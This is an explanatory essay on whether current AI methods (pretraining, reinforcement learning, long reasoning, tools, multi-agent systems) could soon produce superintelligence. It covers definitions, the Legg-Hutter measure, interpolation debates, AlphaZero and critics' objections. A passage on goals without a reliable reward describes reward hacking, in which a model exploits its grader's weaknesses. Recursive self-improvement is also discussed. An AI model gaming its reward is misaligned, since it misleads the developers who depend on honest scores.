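# Could Current AI Methods Soon Produce a System That Understands the World and Reasons Toward Any Goal?

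## What the claim says and what current methods are

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability in virtually all domains. Mathematicians and philosophers discussed the idea for decades before anyone had a plausible way to build it. Large language models (LLMs) have made it a practical question. LLMs are neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of mostly human writing. Some researchers expect systems built on LLMs to reach superintelligence within years. Others hold that such systems only interpolate, producing answers that lie between examples people have already supplied.

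The claim is that current AI methods will soon produce a system that understands how the world works and can reason toward any goal people give it. It has four conditions, and two people who disagree about the claim may disagree about only one of them.

When AI researchers write about understanding the world, most mean having a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that a system can use to predict the results of an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. In this sense, understanding means predicting successfully, whether or not anything inside the system resembles human comprehension.

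A chess program has a single goal built in, whereas the system in the claim would take as input whatever goal its users set. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligence would cause human extinction, similarly divide intelligence into prediction and steering toward a goal. In an online supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they argue that two excellent predictors with the same information will make similar forecasts, because good predictions have to match reality. Two equally skilled generals, however, can fight on opposite sides, because skill at steering doesn't determine which goal to steer toward.

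A sensible reading of "any goal" is any attainable goal that people might plausibly set. Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI* that an unrestricted class of tasks includes the halting problem (deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it takes goals as input and stays within a fixed margin of the best achievable performance over a sufficiently varied set of simple multi-step goals. An observer can extract this model by setting the agent goals and watching its actions. For example, when a near-optimal agent may aim for either of two outcomes, it chooses the likelier one, so enough such choices reveal the probabilities it is acting on. The proof covers environments whose state the agent can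 fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden states and randomness, and shows that competence at goals made of only two subgoals is enough. The papers rule out a system that reliably achieves varied, many-step goals without a model of the world those goals concern, but neither shows that any LLM is an agent of the kind the theorem describes.

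Steering requires the ability to predict. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an essay in the magazine Reason, argues that the reverse does not follow. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts commute times but cannot clear traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting. This objection is sound but limited, and it is a reason to look for separate evidence on each capacity. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer it by arguing that very good prediction requires some steering, because predicting the physical world sometimes requires designing an experiment, running it, and changing the plan when, for example, the magnets turn out to be too weak.

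Near term means within about five years, or by roughly the end of 2031. Current methods are pretraining on human data, reinforcement learning, long reasoning before an answer, tool use, and many agents working together.

### How high the bar is

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in whom the machine must outperform. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would greatly outdo every human being, however gifted, at every kind of intellectual work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions, describing an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

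Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish superhuman AI from superintelligence in another part of their supplement, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025). They reserve "superhuman AI" for a system that is clearly better overall than the most competent individuals at solving problems and finding out what is true, even if top humans are still better at a few tasks. A superintelligence, in their usage, is so far ahead that no individual or real-world group can compete with it in any practically important domain. They mostly avoid the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) because "human-level" could reasonably mean several different things.

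The most demanding definition comes from Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI for a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. This excludes AlphaGo, which beats everyone at the board game Go but does nothing else. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, which amounts to at least 100,000 person-years of work. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a year.

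The date in the definition fixes the level of technology available to the human side. Without it, people with good enough tools could win any contest by first building a superintelligence and then letting it do the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans no longer improves its performance, but decided against it. An ASI in their sense would not be all-powerful, because some experiments on organisms or economies run at the speed of the physical world and some computations stay intractable on any hardware.

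These differences affect forecasts. A system that outdid the best individual in every field would satisfy Good's definition but might still achieve less than a coordinated research field working for a decade. Two people who disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030 may simply be comparing the system with different individuals or groups.

### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

All these definitions compare intelligence with that of people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define it without that comparison. They began with the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part mathematically.

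At each step, an agent sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent learns its goal from the reward, much as a dog learns a trick from treats, so it needs no language. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one head is the best policy with fair coins, but if the coins have a strong bias, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

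Legg and Hutter admit every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided the total reward it pays never exceeds 1. An agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. Its universal intelligence is the weighted sum of those scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's score in that environment. The sum runs over all environments. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because it has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a weight of 1/1024.

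The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. For example, if an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its fifth value is 58. Test-setters mark 58 as wrong because they think the simpler rule is more likely, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure on which agents score higher, on average, by favoring simpler rules too.

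Suppose the sum covers only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 4 bits and so weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others gets 0.25. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets slightly more, 0.6 × 7/16, or 0.2625. If the specialist's one skill were in the most complex environment, it would get only 0.0625. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an example of this kind of specialist, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

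The best possible agent under this measure is called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with prior probability proportional to 2^(−K). After every observation, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then considers all possible futures, weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for exploration because the expected total already includes any later reward it could gain from what an action reveals. A specialized agent can outperform AIXI in a particular environment, but no agent has a higher weighted average across all of them.

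Nobody can build AIXI, because no algorithm computes K for every input, and even if K were known, summing over all futures would be infeasible in practice. The same obstacle prevents anyone from computing an agent's exact score. The measure is computable only asymptotically, so a practical test has to approximate it (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*). AIXI is therefore a theoretical upper limit, and every real system scores below it.

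Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, cautiously link this theory to language models. Training a very large network to predict internet text can be seen as a resource-limited approximation of AIXI's predicting half, and adding explicit planning would supply the rest. They take this as some support for the view that present methods could go far without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Their caution seems right, because the argument includes no estimate of how much computing power the approximation would need, and a method that works with unlimited computing power may be useless at any practical scale.

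### Which tasks count

The generalist's narrow win in the toy case depended on the weights. Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to a reference machine, the basic computer on which the shortest program runs, and a different machine can shift program lengths by a constant. Suppose another machine describes the simplest environment in one bit instead of two. The weights become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16, and the specialist now beats the generalist by 0.5 to 0.4125, although neither agent has changed. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, though theorists often treat it as harmless because the constant doesn't grow with program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but entirely rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for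 the measure.

Majumdar generalises the worry with a framework in which an agent counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. To prove that the distribution matters, Majumdar considers any agent that does better on one task than on another. If the pass mark is between the two scores, the agent is general under a distribution consisting entirely of the first task but not under one consisting entirely of the second. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" is undefined, rather than false, when no distribution is specified.

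A second theorem shows that any agent failing at even one task will no longer meet the definition if enough of that task is mixed into the distribution. Majumdar describes the necessary shift as arbitrarily small, but the proof guarantees this result only for shifts larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If an agent is allowed to fail 5 percent of the time, it is certain to stop meeting the definition only when the added share of tasks it fails exceeds 5 percent.

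Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had the same disagreement in public in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of LLMs, denied that general intelligence exists at all. Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, because all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged evenly over every conceivable problem (the "no free lunch" theorem). But he considers an architecture general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, whose map of AGI definitions The Decoder described, answer that a definition isn't general if it is limited to what humans can do.

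Genewein and colleagues give a simpler reply for the claim about superintelligence, which is to restrict the tasks to those of current and future human interest. A hard restriction loses many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, which matters to theorists but hardly at all to someone who wants to know whether a machine could run a laboratory or a company. Majumdar's first proof does not undermine this reply, since nobody would call success at a single task general, and Majumdar accepts that the term has a meaning once someone specifies the distribution. The objection still applies to careless evidence. A high benchmark score measures performance on the tasks in that benchmark, and its relevance to "any given goal" depends on how well those tasks represent people's actual goals.

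### How developers train and run a language model

In pretraining, the first stage, software cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. After "the sky this morning is", a good model gives high probability to "blue" and "grey" and almost none to "plaid". The training program compares the output with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of that token. It repeats this step across trillions of tokens.

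The model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token. Using the probability itself as the score would reward overconfidence. If an outcome had an 80 percent chance, a model would average 0.8 by treating it as certain, but only 0.68 by giving it 80 percent and the alternative 20 percent. Under the logarithmic rule, the 80/20 split scores higher, because a model that gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Grammar, facts and patterns of argument all help to predict text, so a network that has learned them scores better.

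A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow requests, so developers train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses, then by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward can be verifiable, meaning that an automatic check computes it. The model produces many attempts at a problem, the checker runs a software test or submits the proof to a proof-checking program, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages, often built on synthetic RL tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use. "Trained on human text" is therefore an incomplete description of a 2026 model, though whether the added training takes a model beyond its human material is a separate question.

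Developers normally freeze a model's parameters after training. In use, the model can draw on anything in its context, the text it is currently processing, but it keeps nothing permanently. Most recent additions work around that limit or give the frozen network more time. With long reasoning, the model generates pages of intermediate steps before its answer, and can try an approach, find an error and start again. It may also produce many answers, from which another procedure selects one. With tools, the model outputs a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, ordinary software executes the command, and the result goes back into the context. An LLM that repeats this loop to carry out a task is called an agent.

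Several agents can divide a task. They are often copies of one model with different instructions, which gives them an advantage over human teams because a copy can include everything the original has in memory. But Genewein and colleagues find that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial. The gains often come from working in parallel, which speeds up a large task but doesn't necessarily make a harder one possible.

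### When AI designs its successor

Much of the dispute about current methods is over what counts as a current method. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Hassabis had called existing AI systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that both he and LeCun had said LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, who work for Hassabis's company, likewise describe a fairly broad consensus that the recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning, long reasoning and tools is insufficient for AGI as it stands. The missing ingredients they name include learning that continues after training, much larger working memory and reliable decision-making in interactive settings. But they class these as evolutions of the present approach, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. A sceptic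 who says that LLMs will not reach AGI and an optimist who expects an LLM with continual learning to reach it may therefore be predicting the same developments.

A harder case arises when AI does the inventing. In 1965, Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In this process, now called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. It could begin well before superintelligence, once systems are good at AI research.

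Two people could agree on how superintelligence was built and still disagree about whether current methods had succeeded. Suppose that in 2029 a large group of LLM agents designs a new kind of network that learns from cameras and robots, with no text pretraining, and that this network becomes superintelligent. A forecaster who had predicted superintelligence from today's systems would feel vindicated, because those systems led to it without a human breakthrough. So would a critic who had said that no text-trained predictor could be superintelligent.

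Only some forms of self-improvement raise this difficulty. Genewein and colleagues distinguish changes to a system's code and design from improvements through data, as when a model's best reasoning becomes training material for the next model, and from better division of labour among agents. A system that improved only through data or teamwork would still be a product of current methods on any reasonable reading. The difficulty arises with new designs, and even there the boundary is unclear, because AI already helps to write research code, tune training runs and lay out chips, so every new model is partly the work of earlier ones.

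Cases where people invent the new method are easier to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares think that greater scale might be enough, or that it might take one more brilliant algorithmic idea, or four, and that nobody knows which. If people supply an idea that replaces current methods, then current methods did not produce the system on their own.

The broad reading, which counts successors, is easier to satisfy in one respect, because an LLM would only have to be good enough at research to find a system that could become superintelligent. But critics argue that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones, a limit they call the abstraction barrier. If they are right, LLMs may also fail to invent a fundamentally different successor, and progress would again depend on people. Evidence that LLMs fall short of general reasoning therefore counts directly against the narrow reading, but it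 counts against the broad one only if the same weakness stops them from doing original AI research.

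## Whether training on human text limits a model to interpolation

Critics who doubt that language models can go much further often say that they only interpolate. In *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks*, Samadi and Schuppert (2025) extend this claim to all AI algorithms, writing that by design they "cannot extrapolate; they can only interpolate". A participant in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, also saw strong theoretical reasons for the claim, but added that most human work, including science, is interpolation too.

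"Interpolation" has three meanings in this debate. In the geometric sense, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the region that its training examples enclose. In the statistical sense, it interpolates when the input comes from the same probability distribution as the training data. In the conceptual sense, it interpolates when its output only recombines ideas that people already have. A new sonnet about a broken dishwasher would almost certainly be extrapolation in the geometric sense, even though sonnets and dishwashers are both common in the training text and the poem may contain no new ideas.

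### The geometric sense

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers, so each input is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The convex hull of a set of points is the region they enclose, which consists of all their weighted averages. On a line, it is the stretch between the smallest and largest points. On a flat board with a pin at each point, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins.

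Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new inputs almost never fall inside the hull. They start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi published in 1988. Pick N training points uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions, then pick one more. As d grows, the probability that the extra point falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is above the following threshold, and to 0 if N is below it:

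N = 2^(d/2) / d

The threshold is about 670,000 points in 50 dimensions, 11 trillion in 100 (2^50 / 100), and 6 × 10^27 in 200. These figures are approximate because the theorem describes a limit, but they show how fast the requirement grows. LLMs typically represent each token as a vector with thousands of dimensions.

This happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. Shrinking the radius of a 100-dimensional ball by 5 percent removes more than 99 percent of its volume, since 0.95^100 is about 0.006. So nearly every random point lies in a thin outer shell, and very few other points lie farther out to surround it.

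Real data do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections. They cut out patches of increasing size and measured what share of the test patches fell inside the hull of the training patches. That share fell exponentially as the patches grew, and became negligible well before they reached full image size.

Many researchers think natural images and sentences occupy a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the larger space. This does not bring new points back inside the hull, because the hull depends on how many dimensions the surface bends through. For example, a coil spring is a one-dimensional wire, but its convex hull is a solid three-dimensional cylinder. Balestriero and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data on a one-dimensional curve.

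The result is less clear for the representations that networks learn. Balestriero and colleagues passed images through a trained network, which turned each into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, at least 90 percent of test images fell inside the training hull. With 30, the share was 14 percent for the easiest of the three image collections and at most 1 percent for the other two. By contrast, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) reports that most test examples lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer, just before a network's output. It also reports that closeness to the training data predicts accuracy better than hull membership does.

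The literal claim that networks work only inside the hull of their training inputs is false, because almost every new image or sentence lies outside that hull and networks still handle many of them. But a point can lie outside the hull without being new in any interesting way. A photograph of a familiar cat in slightly different light is probably outside it, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a network can handle anything truly unfamiliar.

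Whether a task requires a network to interpolate or extrapolate can depend on how the input is represented. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes an older experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. Although 7 lies between 6 and 8 on the number line, every even number in binary ends in 0, so a final 1 never occurred in training.

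Freeborn thinks both sides of the geometric dispute are probably right. Most predictions fall outside the convex hull of the training data but close to the manifold the data lie on, and networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond that manifold. Samadi and Schuppert defend their claim with a similar hypothesis, which is reasonable but no longer about convex hulls. They argue that a video generator can show a new walk through New York because it was trained on so many videos of New York and similar cities that it only has to fill gaps locally.

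### The statistical and conceptual senses

In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define extrapolation, roughly, as reliable prediction on token sequences that do not occur in the training corpus. They had a model replace the preceding text with a variant close in meaning before predicting the next token. This consistently improved its predictions on unseen sequences, and its performance on familiar ones stayed competitive.

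By that strict standard, LLMs extrapolate all the time, because most long sentences are new. A looser standard, under which a model extrapolates only if its training data make that kind of input unlikely, is closer to what critics mean but harder to apply. As another participant in the Leiter Reports discussion pointed out, nobody can easily say what an LLM's training distribution is when it includes a large part of the internet.

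The statistical worry is strongest where data are scarce. Samadi and Schuppert give the example of intensive care, where several failing organs affect one another and few past patients resemble the current one. They accept that a model could still extrapolate with the help of general knowledge. But they argue that if people supply that knowledge, the model cannot surpass those people, and if the model extracts it from the data, nothing guarantees that the pattern continues beyond the data.

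The second half of the dilemma applies equally to human scientists, who cannot be certain that a regularity will hold in a new case, so they test it. Samadi and Schuppert's argument is about a system "operating solely on the available data", but a model that can run experiments or software is not limited to that data. Their argument therefore supports doubts about reliability in unfamiliar conditions, which tests can measure, more than it supports an absolute limit.

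The abstraction barrier is a claim about interpolation in the conceptual sense. Genewein and colleagues attribute it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner and illustrate it with a thought experiment, in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. On this view, today's models inherited concepts such as force from people, who extracted them from experience by slow trial and error.

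The thought experiment is plausible, but no single person in 1650 could have reached general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries of instruments, experiments and argument. A fairer comparison would give the model laboratories and time, and nobody knows how that would turn out. Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question. They also suggest that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if the barrier kept each system near the human level.

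### The imitation ceiling

Suppose a model predicted human text perfectly. If someone asked it for a proof or a diagnosis, it would write what a human would write, mistakes included. Its training would never reward it for writing anything better, so its ability would stop at the human level.

The online essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for explosive self-improvement) argues that an LLM trained on human text would struggle to extrapolate far beyond human intelligence. An enormous LLM might portray an average person better than any novelist could, but that person would still be average, and the training text contains nothing by anyone with an IQ of 1,000. The essay supposes that a model might extrapolate from real people to someone with an IQ of about 240, but that any further step would require a new internet's worth of text by simulated people at that level. If that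 step needed 2.4 times as much text as the original internet, and each piece took 2.4 times as much computation to produce, the total would be about 5.8 times the computation needed for the first internet. Each later step would take even more. The numbers are only illustrative, since someone with an IQ of 240 is not 2.4 times as intelligent as an average person.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the ceiling for a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts. In its setting, a randomly chosen expert responds to each input in the training data. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model learns the average of the experts' probability distributions. If it samples its outputs from that average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which is below the best expert's score unless all the experts are equally good. For example, if the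 experts score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the model's expected score is 0.6.

The proof depends on random sampling from the learned distribution and on training by imitation alone. Developers can change both.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer of the line "10,403 = 101 × 103" only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model that has read as far as "10,403 =" has to find the factors. An ordinary computer can multiply two thousand-digit primes in an instant, but no known method could recover them from their product on any existing machine.

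Other text also depends on things its writer did not have to work out. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, so predicting it from the methods section requires knowledge of the subject that the scientists may have lacked before they ran the experiment. A writer may spend hours revising a paragraph, while the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Predicting which error someone will make can also take more insight than making it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a character's errors convincingly without being equally prone to error herself.

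This shows that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not that real networks get that far. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader saw no reason to think that present architectures, with realistic amounts of data and computing power, would ever become such good predictors. Another disputed the essay's claim that the training task is harder than being a human, because human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was answering only the argument that imitating human text cannot make a model smarter than the text. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a similar parallel with people and concludes that describing the training task does not settle what kind of thinker the training produces.

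A model can also have a skill without using it. For example, a model that can predict a weak chess player's every blunder may understand the position well, but if the prompt calls for that player's next move, the correct output is still a blunder. The skill is useful only if prompting or later training brings it out.

Another commenter described LeCun's argument that even excellent prediction may not produce good long answers. Once a model makes a mistake, such as writing that a queen has left the board when it hasn't, it continues from a text unlike any in its training data, and further mistakes become more likely. If each token had a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the answer, about 63 percent of 1,000-token answers would be ruined. This assumes the model never corrects an error. Someone replied in the same thread that people also write down wrong moves and then correct them. Models that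 reason at length before answering can also correct their mistakes, which makes the argument much weaker now than it was in 2023.

### Combining many imperfect sources

A model can also surpass the people it imitates because it learns from millions of them at once. Suppose three judges decide each case independently, and each is right two thirds of the time. All three are right in 8 cases out of 27, and exactly two are right in another 12, so the majority is right in 20 out of 27, or 74 percent. With five such judges, the figure is 79 percent. The majority does better than a single judge because the judges make different mistakes. If they all erred in the same cases, the majority would be right only two thirds of the time.

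A language model can take such a vote through its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. At a temperature of 1, it picks each token with the probability it has learned. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable token. Suppose 40 percent of players would find the best move in a chess position, while the rest would spread across a dozen worse ones. A model that learned these proportions would play the best move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1 and almost always near 0.

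Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained small language models on written records of moves, without a board or the rules, and kept only games by players below a certain rating. The models with a limit of 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. The model with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

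Most of the gain came from a few critical positions. For the model with the 1,000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of its moves that matched the chess program Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays roughly like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that this relationship does not hold between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. Consistent with this, stronger players' moves varied less in the positions the researchers could compare, so there was less random error to cancel out.

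In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places, then trained the language model GPT-2 on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20 percent of the facts right. The model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts who knew a fact agreed with one another, while the others gave many different wrong answers.

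Abreu and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms, one of which is cancelling errors. A model can also learn from the right people on each subject, if experts write more about what they know. It will then combine a lawyer's knowledge of law with a cryptographer's knowledge of codes, and so have broader knowledge than any individual. Finally, it can combine facts that no single source knew together. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a model that learned both facts can name the country of birth.

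These mechanisms let a model do better than the best individual, but a vote cannot find the right answer to a question that most people get wrong for the same reason. If each of the three judges is right only one third of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right in 7 cases out of 27, or 26 percent, which is worse than any one of them. Many scientific discoveries began with an answer that most experts would have rejected. Zhang and colleagues warn readers not to take their result as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Joining facts from different sources goes further than voting and could produce valuable discoveries, but it is still interpolation in the conceptual sense.

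### Rewards for results

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, whether or not its answer resembles anything a person would write. The clearest early case is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules, without any human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

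AlphaZero's neural network starts with random parameters. For any position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and usually arrives at a better choice of move than the network alone. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way. At the end, the rules supply the result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the following error, apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large:

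(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it. The sum is over the possible moves, where π is the probability the search assigned to each move and p is the probability the network assigned to it. The first part trains the network to judge positions, and the second trains it to match the search's move probabilities without searching. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which provides better training examples for the next round.

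AlphaZero learned chess without human games to imitate, so an imitation ceiling could not apply to it. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it also rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings.

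AlphaZero also bears on the conceptual sense. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. The researchers gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may hold knowledge beyond what humans knew about chess. This is evidence against a strong form of the abstraction barrier, which holds that a neural network could never form a useful concept that people had not given it. It is weaker evidence about science, because AlphaZero's designers told it what the pieces were and how they moved, while a scientist has to work out which objects and quantities matter.

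Unlike AlphaZero, LLMs start from human text, which usually gives them a useful first attempt but may also steer them towards familiar approaches. Experiments are needed to determine how far RL takes them beyond what pretraining provided. Developers can still apply the basic loop by training a new model on its predecessor's best reasoning, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. Genewein and colleagues think that this might also relieve the shortage of new human text that some forecasters expect within the decade. Selecting the best reasoning is essential, because there is evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving or get worse.

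### Goals without a cheap and reliable reward

AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion positions (700,000 batches of 4,096), and the rules of the game supplied a correct final result for every one with almost no computation. Software tests and proof checkers play a similar role for LLMs, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in programming and in mathematics, where it has now proved long-open conjectures. In a postscript, *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* exempts these fields from its argument but expresses doubt that the exemption covers all of science and engineering.

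*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to go further. Creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with other people or systems often have several good outcomes, whose value may depend on taste or on consequences much later. Developers can train a second model to imitate human judgments, or ask an LLM to grade the answers, but the score is only a proxy for what they want. The model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, which is called reward hacking.

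Some methods reward a model for answers that agree with most of its other answers to the same question. This is again a majority vote, but all the votes come from one model and may share its errors. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer, this training would make it give that answer more often.

Even a perfect checker does not help if the model never succeeds. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares the reward for each with the average:

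advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the successes have an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers can start with easier problems or reward partial progress, but they may not know which steps toward a new scientific theory count as progress.

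Genewein and colleagues call the general form of this difficulty the evaluation problem. Improving a system beyond the human level in every field would require a numerical measure of general ability that could be taken frequently and still worked when no human could judge the answers. Nobody has such a measure. Physical experiments are also slow. A system can play millions of games of chess in a day, but it cannot run millions of ten-year drug trials or repeatedly test a company's possible plans to find out which would have succeeded.

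LLMs may not need direct rewards for every goal. People start companies and design drug trials without thousands of practice runs, largely by applying what they learned elsewhere. If the reasoning LLMs learn from proofs and programs transfers in the same way, training with rewards in a few fields could be enough for many others. If it doesn't, LLMs could become far better than people wherever an automatic checker exists and stay much closer to the human level elsewhere.

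## What critics say language models lack

Several prominent AI researchers accept that language models are useful and even superhuman at some tasks, but argue that the models lack something a general reasoner needs. These critics disagree about what is missing, so a technique that met one critic's objection might not address the others'.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to LLMs. In a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argued that planning requires a world model, because a planner has to compare the predicted results of possible actions. He also argued that learning to predict text does not teach a model to predict the results of actions in the physical world. He concluded that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence,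 and that agents built on them act without being able to predict what their actions will do.

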